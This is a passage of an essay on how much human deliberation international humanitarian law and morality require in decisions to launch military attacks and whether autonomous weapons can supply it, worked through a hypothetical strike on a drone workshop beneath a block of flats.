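# Moral and legal deliberation in decisions to launch attacks, and whether machines can do any of it

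## What is decided when an attack is launched, and what is human control over it?

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as an act of violence against an adversary, whether in offence or in defence. Both a single rifle shot and an air raid can count. Before armed forces launch an attack, someone has to judge whether the law permits them to strike the target, how much harm to civilians is acceptable and whether the attack should go ahead. International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, requires the people who make these judgements to pick lawful targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions.

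Some software analyses intelligence and recommends targets to a person, while some weapons, once switched on, select and strike targets without one. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about how much of the decision to launch an attack must remain with people. Much of the debate concerns deliberation, which means considering the reasons for and against an attack, with enough time and information, and being able to decide against it. Someone who cannot call off an attack is therefore not deliberating in this sense, however carefully they think about it.

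### One attack, step by step

Suppose a surveillance drone spots a truck-mounted rocket launcher on the edge of a town, and nobody had planned for it that morning. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a U.S. Air Force manual for the staffs who run air campaigns, divides this kind of attack into six steps, colloquially called the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

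Finding the launcher with a drone depends on choices people make before the drone takes off. A commander ranks the kinds of target that matter, and staff decide which areas the sensors should watch and what deserves a second look. Fixing means establishing what the object is and exactly where it is. Staff in the air operations centre, or the air component commander who is in charge of the campaign's air forces, decide whether to take further sensors off other work and turn them on the object. Before the attack can go on, somebody has to conclude that the object is an enemy rocket launcher. If the truck turns out to be carrying drainpipes, the attack should end there. Tracking means keeping the truck in view. If the operators lose it, they may have to identify it again.

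Most of the weighing happens in the step called "target". Staff check the launcher against the law, the rules of engagement (a state's own orders about when its forces may use force) and a list of things that no one may strike. They estimate the damage to nearby houses, choose a weapon and ask for approval. The joint force commander, who runs the whole campaign, decides who can approve attacks on which unplanned targets. Then an aircrew or a drone operator engages the target by releasing the weapon. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), by the philosopher Peter Asaro, quotes Brian Burridge, a British air commander in the Iraq war, who expected the person releasing the weapon to make a last assessment, on the spot, of whether the harm to civilians would be proportionate.

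According to *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), the assessment after a strike covers both whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful, but lawfulness can be hard to establish from the air because civilian harm may stay hidden until somebody inspects the site.

All of this may have to happen within minutes. If the drone that finds the launcher also carries missiles, the first two steps nearly merge, and its operators may strike without a long round of approvals.

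A planned attack is slower and involves far more people. Ekelhof describes NATO's process, drawing on interviews and conversations with over fifty military practitioners. The alliance's council of member states approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The joint force commander turns the council's political aims into military objectives. Analysts study how the enemy's systems work together, sometimes for months, and propose particular targets, which a board reviews with legal and other advisers. The commander approves each target, rejects it or suspends it, for example because there is too little intelligence. Specialists match a weapon to the target and estimate the collateral damage, or unintended harm to civilians and their surroundings. The commander then gives final approval and assigns the mission, and only after that does the crew begin its own detailed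 planning. Under the American doctrine, the authority to engage passes from the commander to the operators who carry out the approved mission.

Ekelhof concludes that a debate focused on the weapon misses most of the places where people gain or lose control, because intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting and people select the target long before any weapon is released. She is right about planned attacks. Her argument is harder to apply to the launcher, because neither the council nor the board ever heard of it, and any judgement about this particular truck must come from a few people in a few minutes.

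### Autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share it, and the wording that government experts negotiated in Geneva for lethal systems largely follows it. Asaro distinguishes autonomous weapon systems from other weapons by the "target" and "engage" steps of the kill chain. A machine can do all the finding and tracking without being an autonomous weapon system.

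Phalanx, a gun system that defends American warships, is a real example of an autonomous weapon. In its automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit, and no person picks out the missile. Such weapons are decades old. Lundgren and Wood point out that the standard definition also covers anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions, and even landmines. The British Ministry of Defence for a time preferred a much narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". This allowed the ministry to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition serves a political aim at the expense of the discussion, and their objection is hard to dispute.

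Sari (2026) observes that armed forces have so far used these weapons mainly against targets such as enemy missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians, and expects machine learning to extend their use to more kinds of target and surroundings. It is harder to decide whether a truck on the edge of a town is a military objective than whether a missile heading for a ship is one.

*Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023), a report by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, explains the difference by what the person who activates the weapon knows. Sensor processing determines the object, time and place of the attack, so that person does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. This is accurate, but the campaign goes too far in concluding that no person is involved in the decision to use force, because somebody chose to switch the weapon on in that place and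 at that time. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) bases its defence of such weapons on that choice, arguing that they can be lawful in many situations if people follow steps like NATO's and keep the critical decisions about when and how to use them. The two sides disagree about whether such a general decision is enough.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the decision. Ekelhof's examples from 2018 are modest. DCiDE estimates collateral damage, and the Capability Analysis Tool estimates how effective a given weapon would be. Companies claim much more for newer products. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes an advertisement by the American company Anduril, which says its product Lattice lets soldiers turn data into decisions at "machine speed". The advertisement isn't evidence of how well Lattice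 performs, but it indicates what Anduril thinks armies want.

An autonomous weapon system can differ very little from a decision-support system. Asaro notes that an autonomous weapon system need not be a single object, since a computer in one country could take images from a drone in another and direct a missile from a third location. If a person has to press a button to approve each target, the same equipment becomes a decision-support system. How much control a human has over the attack then depends on what that person does.

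### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role by where the person stands in relation to a loop, the cycle of decisions that ends in the use of force. With a human *in* the loop, the machine doesn't fire until a person acts. With a human *on* the loop, the machine selects targets and fires while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody supervises the machine once it is running. The American definition counts a supervised weapon as autonomous because it can fire without further input.

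These labels describe a person's position but very little of what the person contributes. Ekelhof mentions aircraft that release flares and other countermeasures automatically after the crew has flicked a "consent" switch at the start of the mission. It is unclear whether that crew is in the loop, since it agreed in advance to something it could not yet see. Similarly, the supervisor of a weapon that fires within a second or two has a formal veto that may be worthless in practice.

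### Control, judgement and responsibility

Talk of "human control" tends not to distinguish between physical control of the weapon, judgement about the attack and responsibility for it. Asaro illustrates the difference with a poorly trained person who is shown a stream of targets on a screen and told to verify each one and press a button. He has complete physical control, since no weapon fires unless he presses the button. But he has no time and no information beyond the screen, and Asaro thinks he may be no better than an automaton. Asaro argues that we would still call him to account, but would hold him less responsible for a decision he made under such conditions, and that the people who design or use a system that creates those conditions act irresponsibly themselves.

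Other combinations are ordinary. The legal adviser on NATO's targeting board judges an attack and never touches the weapon. A fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers for the facts behind the decision, and a computer then steers the missile. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) still counts that pilot as in control.

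A commander can be responsible for an attack that she neither judged nor carried out. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes, describes the existing rule that commanders answer for the crimes of subordinates under their effective control if they failed to prevent or punish those crimes. Devitt takes this rule as a model for machines and suggests that commanders can be responsible without constant direct control. Critics fear that nobody will answer for an attack on the wrong target, because the person who activated the weapon did not choose what it hit.

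### Where the demand for deliberation came from

In September 2009 Asaro and three colleagues, Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow, formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In its mission statement, the committee called for discussion of a ban on armed autonomous machines and said that machines should not make the decision to kill people. Asaro argued for this in 2012, writing that IHL obliges combatants to consider deliberately the loss of life and property that their possible actions may cause, and does not give them a specific calculation to perform.

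From this, Asaro derived conditions for a legitimate lethal decision. A human must take part, but that is not enough. The person who verifies the target and initiates the force must also have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the result. Asaro wanted a treaty that requires such a decision for every use of force.

Many attacks that involve no autonomous weapon would also fail these conditions. Asaro anticipated this objection, and argues that armies' ability to degrade a person's judgement to the level of a machine's is no reason to lower the standard. But Horowitz and Scharre's pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to shoot at an enemy fighter, and few people would call the shot illegitimate for that reason. Either seconds are enough when the question is simple, or some of the deliberation took place earlier, in training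 and in the orders for the mission. Asaro's conditions leave this open, and a defender of autonomous weapons can use either answer.

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a British argument a year later. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The following month, the British campaign group Article 36 published *Killer Robots* (2013), which compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. In that note, the ministry had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. The ministry had considered this entirely legal, provided someone could show that the system assessed the legal principles appropriately.

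The promise and the note are compatible only if "human control" means very little. Somebody always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, Article 36 replied, and that is clearly not sufficient. The group therefore demanded *meaningful* control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements:

- **Information.** Operators and planners must know about the target area, the reason why any object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there.
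- **Action.** A person must take a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Article 36's list and Asaro's both include information and accountability. Article 36 adds the positive step and has no separate entries for time or training, but it also says that control stops being meaningful when a system makes several attacks that each need specific and timely consideration.

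Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) took the idea to Geneva that November and asked the states party to this arms treaty at what point human control stops being meaningful. The phrase "meaningful human control" spread more quickly than any answer to that question. In 2014, *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some might then mean control over the weapon, and others control over its critical functions, such as selecting targets. This matters because a commander can have a well-tested weapon that responds to commands and has a working off switch, yet know nothing about the truck it is about to hit.

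Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a platitude. They also found its supporters divided over whether it only helps armies comply with existing law or adds a new requirement to it. Roff and Moyes worried less about the word "meaningful", which they thought signals that policymakers still have to work out what sort of control is necessary. As a minimum standard, they held that a person who presses "fire" at a computer's prompt, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Diplomats in Geneva have since turned to a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

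Changing the formula does not settle what the human contribution is for. Asaro distinguished the empirical question of whether a machine could make these decisions to an acceptable standard from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. Answering yes to the first would not settle the second. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky 2025) argues against autonomous weapon systems even if they follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do. Anyone who holds that position must explain what human weighing is good for if a machine would break the rules less often. Why must anyone weigh an attack before launching it, and can a machine do any of the weighing?

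## What does the law require an attacker to weigh?

Nearly everything the law requires a commander to consider before an attack is in Articles 48 to 58 of a treaty, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which take up seven pages in the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 1977). As Sari and Evans (2026) explain in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, the drafters deliberately kept the rules general because war is confusing and changeable, and loosely worded duties can apply in situations that nobody foresaw. As a result, states have long disagreed about what some of the words require, and many of these disagreements remain unresolved.

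### A drone workshop under a block of flats

Suppose enemy soldiers assemble attack drones in a workshop on the ground floor of a block of flats. Families live upstairs. A soldier brings in the parts by lorry from another town. The opposing commander wants to put the workshop out of action, and her staff offer her three options.

| Option | What the attacker does | Chance of success | Civilian deaths expected |
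|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drops a large bomb on the workshop now | 95% | 14 |
| B | Fires a small munition at the workshop when most residents are out | 80% | 3 |
| C | Hits the delivery lorry outside town | 50% | 0.2 |

The bomb or the small munition would destroy the workshop itself, while destroying the lorry would, with luck, cut off the workshop's supply of parts. The expected deaths are averages over the ways the attack might go, so 0.2 may mean a one-in-five chance that a single passer-by dies. How staff estimate these figures is a separate problem, and for now the commander takes them as given.

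### Which states the rules bind

The treaty binds only the states that have joined it, which include Russia, China, Britain and France but not the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran or Turkey. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding, applies to all of these countries.

Sandoz, a co-editor of the ICRC's own commentary on the Protocol, argues in *Commentary*, a reply to the treaty's critics, that each rule must be examined separately to decide whether it is also customary law. The ban on attacking civilians is well established as custom. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the United Nations court that tried crimes from the wars of the 1990s, held in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003) that this ban and the ban on indiscriminate attacks reflect customary law that applies in all armed conflicts. The judges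 could also rely on a commitment from May 1992, when the warring parties in Bosnia agreed, under the ICRC's auspices, to apply Articles 48 to 58, among others.

The law on precautions is less settled, though the idea is old. A 1907 Hague convention required naval commanders who fired on military objects in an undefended port to spare the town as much as they could. At a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) in Sanremo, an Israeli military speaker, giving personal views, accepted that custom requires some precautions but said their scope is disputed. An American or Israeli commander who faces the workshop therefore has to sort targets and weigh harm much as a British one does, with minor differences.

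### Sorting targets comes before weighing harm

The ICRC's online casebook summarizes the law as four requirements: lawful weapons and tactics, a lawful target, incidental harm that is not excessive, and all feasible precautions. A commander considers them in a slightly different order, because her staff can't estimate the harm until they have a possible weapon and time of attack in mind.

An attacker must first apply the principle of distinction. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage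 in the circumstances at the time. A workshop that supplies the front with attack drones meets both conditions. If the soldiers moved out last week, leaving it empty, it probably meets neither. A lorry qualifies by its use while it carries motors and batteries to the workshop.

The ban on attacking civilians does not involve weighing one thing against another. In *Blaškić*, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) described targeting civilians as an offence when military necessity does not justify it. The ICTY judges in the later *Galić* case rejected that wording because the treaty ban on attacking civilians contains no exception for necessity. A commander therefore may not bomb flats to frighten a drone factory's workers, however many drones that would stop. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, which the judges defined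 as acts of war likely, by their nature or purpose, to cause actual harm to enemy troops or equipment.

What counts as civilian damage also depends on whether the military objective is the workshop or the whole building. Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (2025), takes the case of enemy forces who use one flat at the top of a tower. He argues that the whole tower is one object, since the rest of the building holds the flat up and the fighters need the stairs or the lift to reach it. The lawyer Luigi Daniele, whom Sari is arguing against, resists treating such buildings as single objects. If the building is one military objective, the wreckage of thirty homes in it does not count as civilian damage, but it would if each flat were a separate object.

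Sari's reasons apply less well to the drone workshop than to his own example. A ground-floor room with a door to the street can be used without the lift or the flats above it, though the flats do depend on the ground floor. Both sides agree that residents are never part of a building, so the 14 deaths count on either view.

### Verification, and what to do with doubt

Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan an attack or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and isn't specially protected, as a hospital would be. The commander's staff might watch the street for a few days, compare the lorry's route with intercepted messages, or use software that recognises vehicles or nominates targets. Sari and Evans stress that people who delegate such a task to a machine keep their legal duty.

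Some doubt usually remains. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 likewise requires them, in case of doubt, to presume that an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house, a block of flats or a school, is not in military use.

The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. Suppose the analysts think it 70 per cent likely that the ground floor houses a drone workshop and 30 per cent likely that it houses a bicycle repair shop. Read literally, the presumption forbids the attack, because there is some doubt. But soldiers are almost never certain, so under that reading they could hardly ever fire at an enemy who hides among civilians.

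The *Galić* judges held that a soldier may not attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant, given the circumstances and the information available to the soldier. Clothing, activity, age and sex may all count as evidence. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof and, according to the ICTY's summary of the case, must show that a reasonable person could not have believed that the victim was a combatant. A soldier can therefore break the rule on doubt and still escape conviction, so verdicts are not a reliable guide to what the rule requires.

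States have disagreed about whether and when an attacker must presume that a target is protected. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to keep her troops safe. The US Department of Defense went further and for years denied, in its law of war manual, that customary law contains such a presumption. In July 2023 it revised the manual and now instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

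Some people want only a weak presumption that a doubtful target is civilian, because some enemies fight without uniforms and benefit whenever an attacker hesitates. Others reply that without a strong presumption, civilians will be harmed because of what the attacker doesn't know. The second argument seems better in the case of the workshop, where nobody is shooting at the commander from the building and she has time for another day of surveillance. It is weaker for a sentry who sees a car speeding towards his checkpoint. Even an army that fully accepts the presumption has to decide whether being 70 per cent sure that a target is military is enough to attack, and the treaty contains no figure.

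### Choosing the weapon and the hour

Once the attacker has established that the target is lawful, they must take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. This duty applies even when the harm would not be excessive. If a commander can get the same result with fewer civilian deaths, she must do so, whatever the value of the target. The duty is easy to overlook because public argument about air strikes tends to be about whether the harm was excessive.

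The large bomb is therefore legally doubtful even before proportionality is considered. The small munition would kill an expected 11 fewer people, but it is 15 percentage points less likely to work, and the treaty does not specify whether "feasible" obliges an attacker to accept a lower chance of success. She would have to use the weakest weapon available if no loss of effectiveness could excuse her. But if any loss could, the duty would require almost nothing, since a bigger bomb nearly always improves the odds a little.

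She may be able to avoid part of the dilemma by planning for a second attempt. If the soldiers would stay after a failed strike, and the bomb's chance of success stayed the same, she could fire the small munition first and keep the bomb in reserve. The workshop would survive only if both failed, so the chance of success would be 99 per cent. She would need the bomb only one time in five, so the expected deaths would be 3 plus a fifth of 14, or 5.8. That plan has a higher chance of success and fewer expected deaths than dropping the bomb at once. It fails if the soldiers would leave after the first explosion, in which case choosing the small munition does lower the chance of success by 15 points.

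A different rule covers the lorry. When an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 requires her to pick the one whose attack endangers civilians least. Attacking the lorry endangers civilians far less than attacking the workshop, but it has only a 50 per cent chance of stopping production, compared with 80 or 95 per cent for the other options. "Similar" allows some difference, since the drafters could have written "equal". Most people would probably say that 50 per cent is not similar to 95, and hesitate over whether it is similar to 80.

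Attackers must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. As Sari and Evans point out, the drafters did not define which effects trigger this duty, what makes a warning effective, or which circumstances excuse an attacker from giving one. A telephone call to the residents half an hour before the bomb falls could save most of the 14, but it would also give the soldiers time to carry out their drones. Whether that excuses the attacker from giving a warning depends on how much of the workshop the soldiers could move in that time, because heavy machine tools would still be there when the bomb fell.

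### When is civilian harm excessive?

Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Sari describes it as a ceiling. An attack that exceeds it is unlawful, but one below it can still be unlawful if the commander ignored a feasible alternative. Proportionality also does not rank the commander's options. The commander must weigh the expected civilian harm of each option against that option's own anticipated military advantage, so all of them could pass or all could fail.

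Several governments, including Romania, Poland and Egypt, opposed this rule at the conference that negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s. They objected that writing it down would in effect permit attacks that kill civilians. Others found it too vague. A third group accepted that it was open to abuse but thought a ban on all incidental harm unrealistic, because soldiers and civilians so often live and move side by side. An ICRC representative defended the limited rule, arguing that armies could actually observe it. The objectors were right that the rule accepts some civilian deaths. States agreed to it only after tying it to the precautionary duties of Article 57, which is a good reason to read the two together.

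The treaty prohibits "excessive" civilian harm but provides no common unit for comparing that harm with military advantage. If the workshop makes a few reconnaissance drones a month, 14 dead residents would look excessive to almost anyone. If it makes the drones that hit a garrison every night and kill dozens of soldiers, many military lawyers would accept the large bomb if there had been no less harmful option. The treaty sets no threshold for the cases in between, so the commander has to judge them.

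The law is a little more definite about the military advantage, which must be "concrete and direct". According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, this means the advantage must be substantial and relatively close, so attackers must leave out gains that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long run. They can count the destruction of the workshop's stock of drones, but not a hope that the explosion will weaken the enemy's will to fight.

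The advantage a commander may count depends on how much of the fighting is treated as one attack. The judges in *Galić* cite the ICRC's reading of "attack" as a specific operation limited in time and place, in a paragraph reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, an organisation that collects war crimes law. Britain declared in 1998 that military advantage means the advantage from the attack considered as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. If the commander strikes six workshops in one night, destroying all six may cripple the enemy's drone force even though destroying any one would hardly matter. On the British reading, she can count some of that larger gain. But if an attacker may also define what "the whole" is, she can make almost any single strike look valuable.

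It is also unclear how an attacker should assess the expected harm to civilians. The treaty uses "expected" in its ordinary sense, not its statistical one. An average of 14 deaths could mean that about 14 people will die, or that there is an even chance of a building collapsing and killing 28 people or of nobody being hurt. The drafters did not specify whether these cases should count alike. It is also unsettled how far beyond the explosion a commander must look, for example whether she must count people who fall ill because the bomb cut the water main. Sari quotes a 2024 ICRC warning that some recent interpretations define military advantage more and more broadly while leaving long-term effects out of the harm. An attacker who does both can justify a great deal of civilian harm without admitting that she values civilians less.

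Daniele proposes a much stricter reading, in which harm is "incidental" only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. An attack likely to hit at least as many civilians and civilian objects as military objectives would then be indiscriminate, whatever its military advantage. The large bomb would be unlawful, and the small munition might be too, since it could hit three residents and only one military objective, the workshop, unless the soldiers working there also count as targets. Sari replies that neither the treaty nor state practice supports this reading. In his view, harm of any amount is incidental if it is an undesired consequence of an attack directed at a military objective. Sari has the stronger legal argument. Daniele's test is also a poor guide to whether the attack is worth the deaths it would cause, because the result could depend on whether two or five soldiers are at work that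 morning.

The commander must count the 14 deaths in full, even though the enemy, by putting a workshop under people's homes, very likely broke its own duty under Article 58 to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. Under the Protocol, the attacker's obligations remain in place when the defender uses civilians as shields. The *Galić* judges also held that a defender's failure to separate military objectives from civilians does not release the attacker from the duties of distinction and proportionality.

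### The reasonable commander

The usual test for judging a commander's decision afterwards comes from the *Galić* case. Major-General Stanislav Galić led the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years, and the tribunal convicted him over a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. To judge whether an attack was proportionate, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this the reasonable commander standard.

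The test is what the attacker could expect, not what happened. If she drops the large bomb while every family in the building is away at a wedding, nobody dies. The attack was still unlawful if she had no idea they were away and 14 deaths would have been excessive. She might instead fire the small munition at eleven in the morning, after a week of watching residents leave for work, on a day when a burst pipe at the school has sent twenty children home. The result would be dreadful, but she may have broken no rule.

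A commander can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know the residents were home if she never asked when they go out. She must make reasonable use of the information she has, including surveillance footage, and Article 57 obliges her to seek more where that is feasible.

The standard fixes the point of view from which an attack is judged, but does much less to fix the values used to judge it. Two well-informed, conscientious officers can agree on every fact about the workshop and still disagree over whether 14 deaths are excessive. If both are reasonable, the test gives no way to choose between them. It does rule out killing hundreds of people to destroy a single drone. *Galić* offers limited help with closer cases because it mainly concerned attacks on civilians, and only secondarily attacks on real military objectives that killed too many civilians. The judges did add that an attack may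 be so clearly disproportionate that a court can infer that civilians were the true target. An unlawful attack is not always a crime, because criminal guilt has further conditions, such as intent or recklessness.

### How much is a soldier's safety worth?

Suppose the small munition has a short range, so a two-person helicopter crew has to carry it past the town's air defences, while the large bomb is dropped from an aircraft flying too high to be hit. Is using the small munition still feasible?

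Sassòli and Quintin, in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, list the risk to the attacker's own forces among the open questions about the word "feasible". In its 1998 declaration, Britain interprets the word as practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Two lives and a helicopter are surely military considerations, but they do not automatically outweigh the risk to civilians. If any risk to the crew made using the small munition unfeasible, soldiers would never have to accept danger for the sake of civilians, and it is hard to see what "constant care" would require of them.

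Disagreement is sharper over proportionality. The philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state's duty to its own soldiers comes before its duty to civilians who are neither its citizens nor under its effective control. Sari holds that citizenship and allegiance have no place in the legal assessment, whatever their moral relevance, and Daniele agrees with him on this point. Sari and Daniele are right about the law, because the Protocol protects civilians regardless of their citizenship or allegiance.

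Some armed forces instead count the crew's survival as part of the military advantage. This is persuasive when the attack itself protects soldiers, for instance because the workshop's drones are killing the garrison. It is much less persuasive as a reason to prefer the bomb, because bombing the building does not make the crew safer than staying at home would. The risk to the crew from using the small munition belongs in the argument about whether that method is feasible. If an uncrewed aircraft can carry the small munition, that risk disappears and cannot be a reason to use the bomb.

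### Calling off the attack

The commander's duties continue after she gives the order. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The duties to verify the target and choose suitable means fall on those who plan or decide on the attack. The clause on cancellation does not specify who must act, so it also applies to those carrying out the attack, such as a pilot or drone operator who sees children walking up the street.

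The Israeli speaker at the IIHL round table described precautions as a continuous obligation that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it. The speaker said it falls on those with both the authority and the practical ability to act. Some states wanted to confine certain precautions to higher levels of command, and Switzerland once made a reservation to this effect but later withdrew it. The speaker saw no reason to read such a limit into the text. The speaker's criterion is more sensible, because an operator who can see the street and abort the strike is often the last person able to prevent a mistake, whatever their rank.

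The clause on cancellation also has a gap. Suppose a few residents return, raising the expected deaths from three to six. If six would still not be excessive, the clause doesn't apply, but the duty to minimise harm favours waiting an hour until they leave again. The operator may have no authority to reschedule the attack and may not know how important the workshop is. He knows more than the commander about the street but less about the reasons for the attack, so someone has to combine what they know in the time that remains.

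### What the rules settle about the workshop

| Rule | A: large bomb now | B: small munition later | C: lorry outside town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Lawful target while the workshop is in use | Lawful target while the workshop is in use | Lawful target while it carries parts |
| Least harmful means and timing | Hard to defend if B is feasible | Acceptable if nothing gentler does about as well | Acceptable |
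| Least dangerous of similar targets | Forbidden only if 50% counts as similar to 95% | Forbidden only if 50% counts as similar to 80% | Required if the advantage is similar |
| Proportionality | Depends on what the drones do | Probably lawful if the workshop matters | Lawful on almost any view |
| Cancellation | Stop if the workshop proves empty | Stop if enough residents come home | Stop if the lorry carries something else |

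The law all but rules out the large bomb, unless the soldiers are about to leave and the small munition would come too late. That leaves the commander with two options, either of which she could probably defend in any court. Choosing the small munition over the lorry raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points but adds 2.8 expected deaths, and no article in the Protocol settles whether she should make that trade.

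She could again try one after the other. If the soldiers stayed where they were after an attack on the lorry, attacking it first and using the small munition only if that failed would succeed nine times in ten and cause an average of 1.7 deaths. That is a higher chance of success and fewer deaths than with the small munition alone, and a commander with enough time would struggle to explain not trying it. But if the burning lorry would warn the soldiers to move the workshop to a cellar that nobody can find, she has to choose one attack or the other.

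### The legal adviser

Few commanders are lawyers, and Article 82 of the Protocol obliges states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to commanders at the appropriate level. The article gives the adviser no veto. Lawyers in the NATO process that Ekelhof described also only advise the commander, who makes the decision. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the adviser may have only minutes and must rely on the information the staff put on the screen.

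An adviser can give firm answers about much of the workshop case. The residents count in full even though the enemy put them in danger, and the commander needs a strong reason to use the large bomb when a small munition will probably be enough. Where states disagree, as they do about soldiers' safety and about whether the building is one object, advisers normally give their own government's position, and a lawyer from an allied state may give a different one.

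Legal training gives no one special authority to judge whether a better chance of destroying the workshop is worth two or three more lives. A good adviser will tell the attacker that the law permits either choice and that the decision is hers. She may also decline to attack. IHL limits how she may fight, but nothing in Articles 48 to 58 obliges her to strike a target just because she lawfully could.

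## What does morality ask of the decision beyond obeying the law?

The commander facing the drone workshop has more than one lawful option, and which she ought to choose, if any, is a moral question. Many philosophers think that an attack can be lawful and still wrong. Some also think it is wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill, even if the machine always complies with the law.

### What soldiers owe the people upstairs

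The usual moral defence of killing civilians as a side effect is the doctrine of double effect. Under it, an act with a good and a bad effect can be permissible if the person aims only at the good effect, doesn't use the bad one as a means to it, and has a weighty enough reason to accept the bad one. The commander aims to destroy the drones. The deaths of the families upstairs would not help her do that, and she would be glad if everyone lived.

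Trumbull (2023), in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, rejects this defence. Trumbull argues that a person must do something morally relevant to forfeit the right to life, and innocent civilians have not. The residents have only gone on living at home. If Trumbull is right, even using the small munition wrongs the three people it kills, and the law permits such wrongs whenever it permits civilian deaths as a side effect. But a country could then hardly fight off an invader who camps in its towns.

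The philosopher Michael Walzer kept the doctrine of double effect in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) but made it more demanding. He argued that an attacker must try to prevent civilian deaths, as well as not intend them, and must accept some risk to herself in doing so. One of his examples is from the memoir of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to clear cellars in a French village. The safe method was to throw a grenade in and look afterwards. But civilians were hiding in some of the cellars, so Richards and his companions shouted down first, even though this would have given any German soldiers inside time to shoot. At one cellar they had shouted twice and were about to pull the pins when a young woman answered and came up the steps.

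Walzer doesn't ask soldiers to accept every risk, since an army that did so could not fight. The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes the dominant view in the just war tradition similarly. It requires soldiers to take a greater risk themselves rather than impose a smaller one on civilians, but only up to a point, and nobody agrees where that point is. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, who put a state's duty to its own soldiers first, reject much of this. Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 that an army should take as much care around foreign civilians as it would around its own citizens.

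The dispute matters less when the danger to soldiers is small. Suppose the two-person helicopter crew carrying the small munition has a one-in-fifty chance of being shot down and killed. On average, 0.04 soldiers would die, whereas the large bomb would probably kill 11 residents. Even someone who valued a soldier's life at a hundred times a resident's would still have to send the helicopter. The argument becomes difficult only if the air defences are much more effective or the difference in civilian deaths is much smaller.

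Walzer's demand is also a reason for armies to use machines. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, reports the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that designers can build robots to take more risk than a soldier would in order to identify a target more reliably. A robot could go down the cellar steps and look. This argument supports sending a machine instead of a soldier, but a person could still control the machine remotely. It supports letting the machine choose the target only if the radio link would fail or the person would be too slow.

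### Soldiers who have done nothing wrong

The law gives soldiers on both sides the same permission to kill each other, whoever started the war. Walzer thinks that morality does too, a view called the moral equality of combatants. McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) argues against it. In outline:

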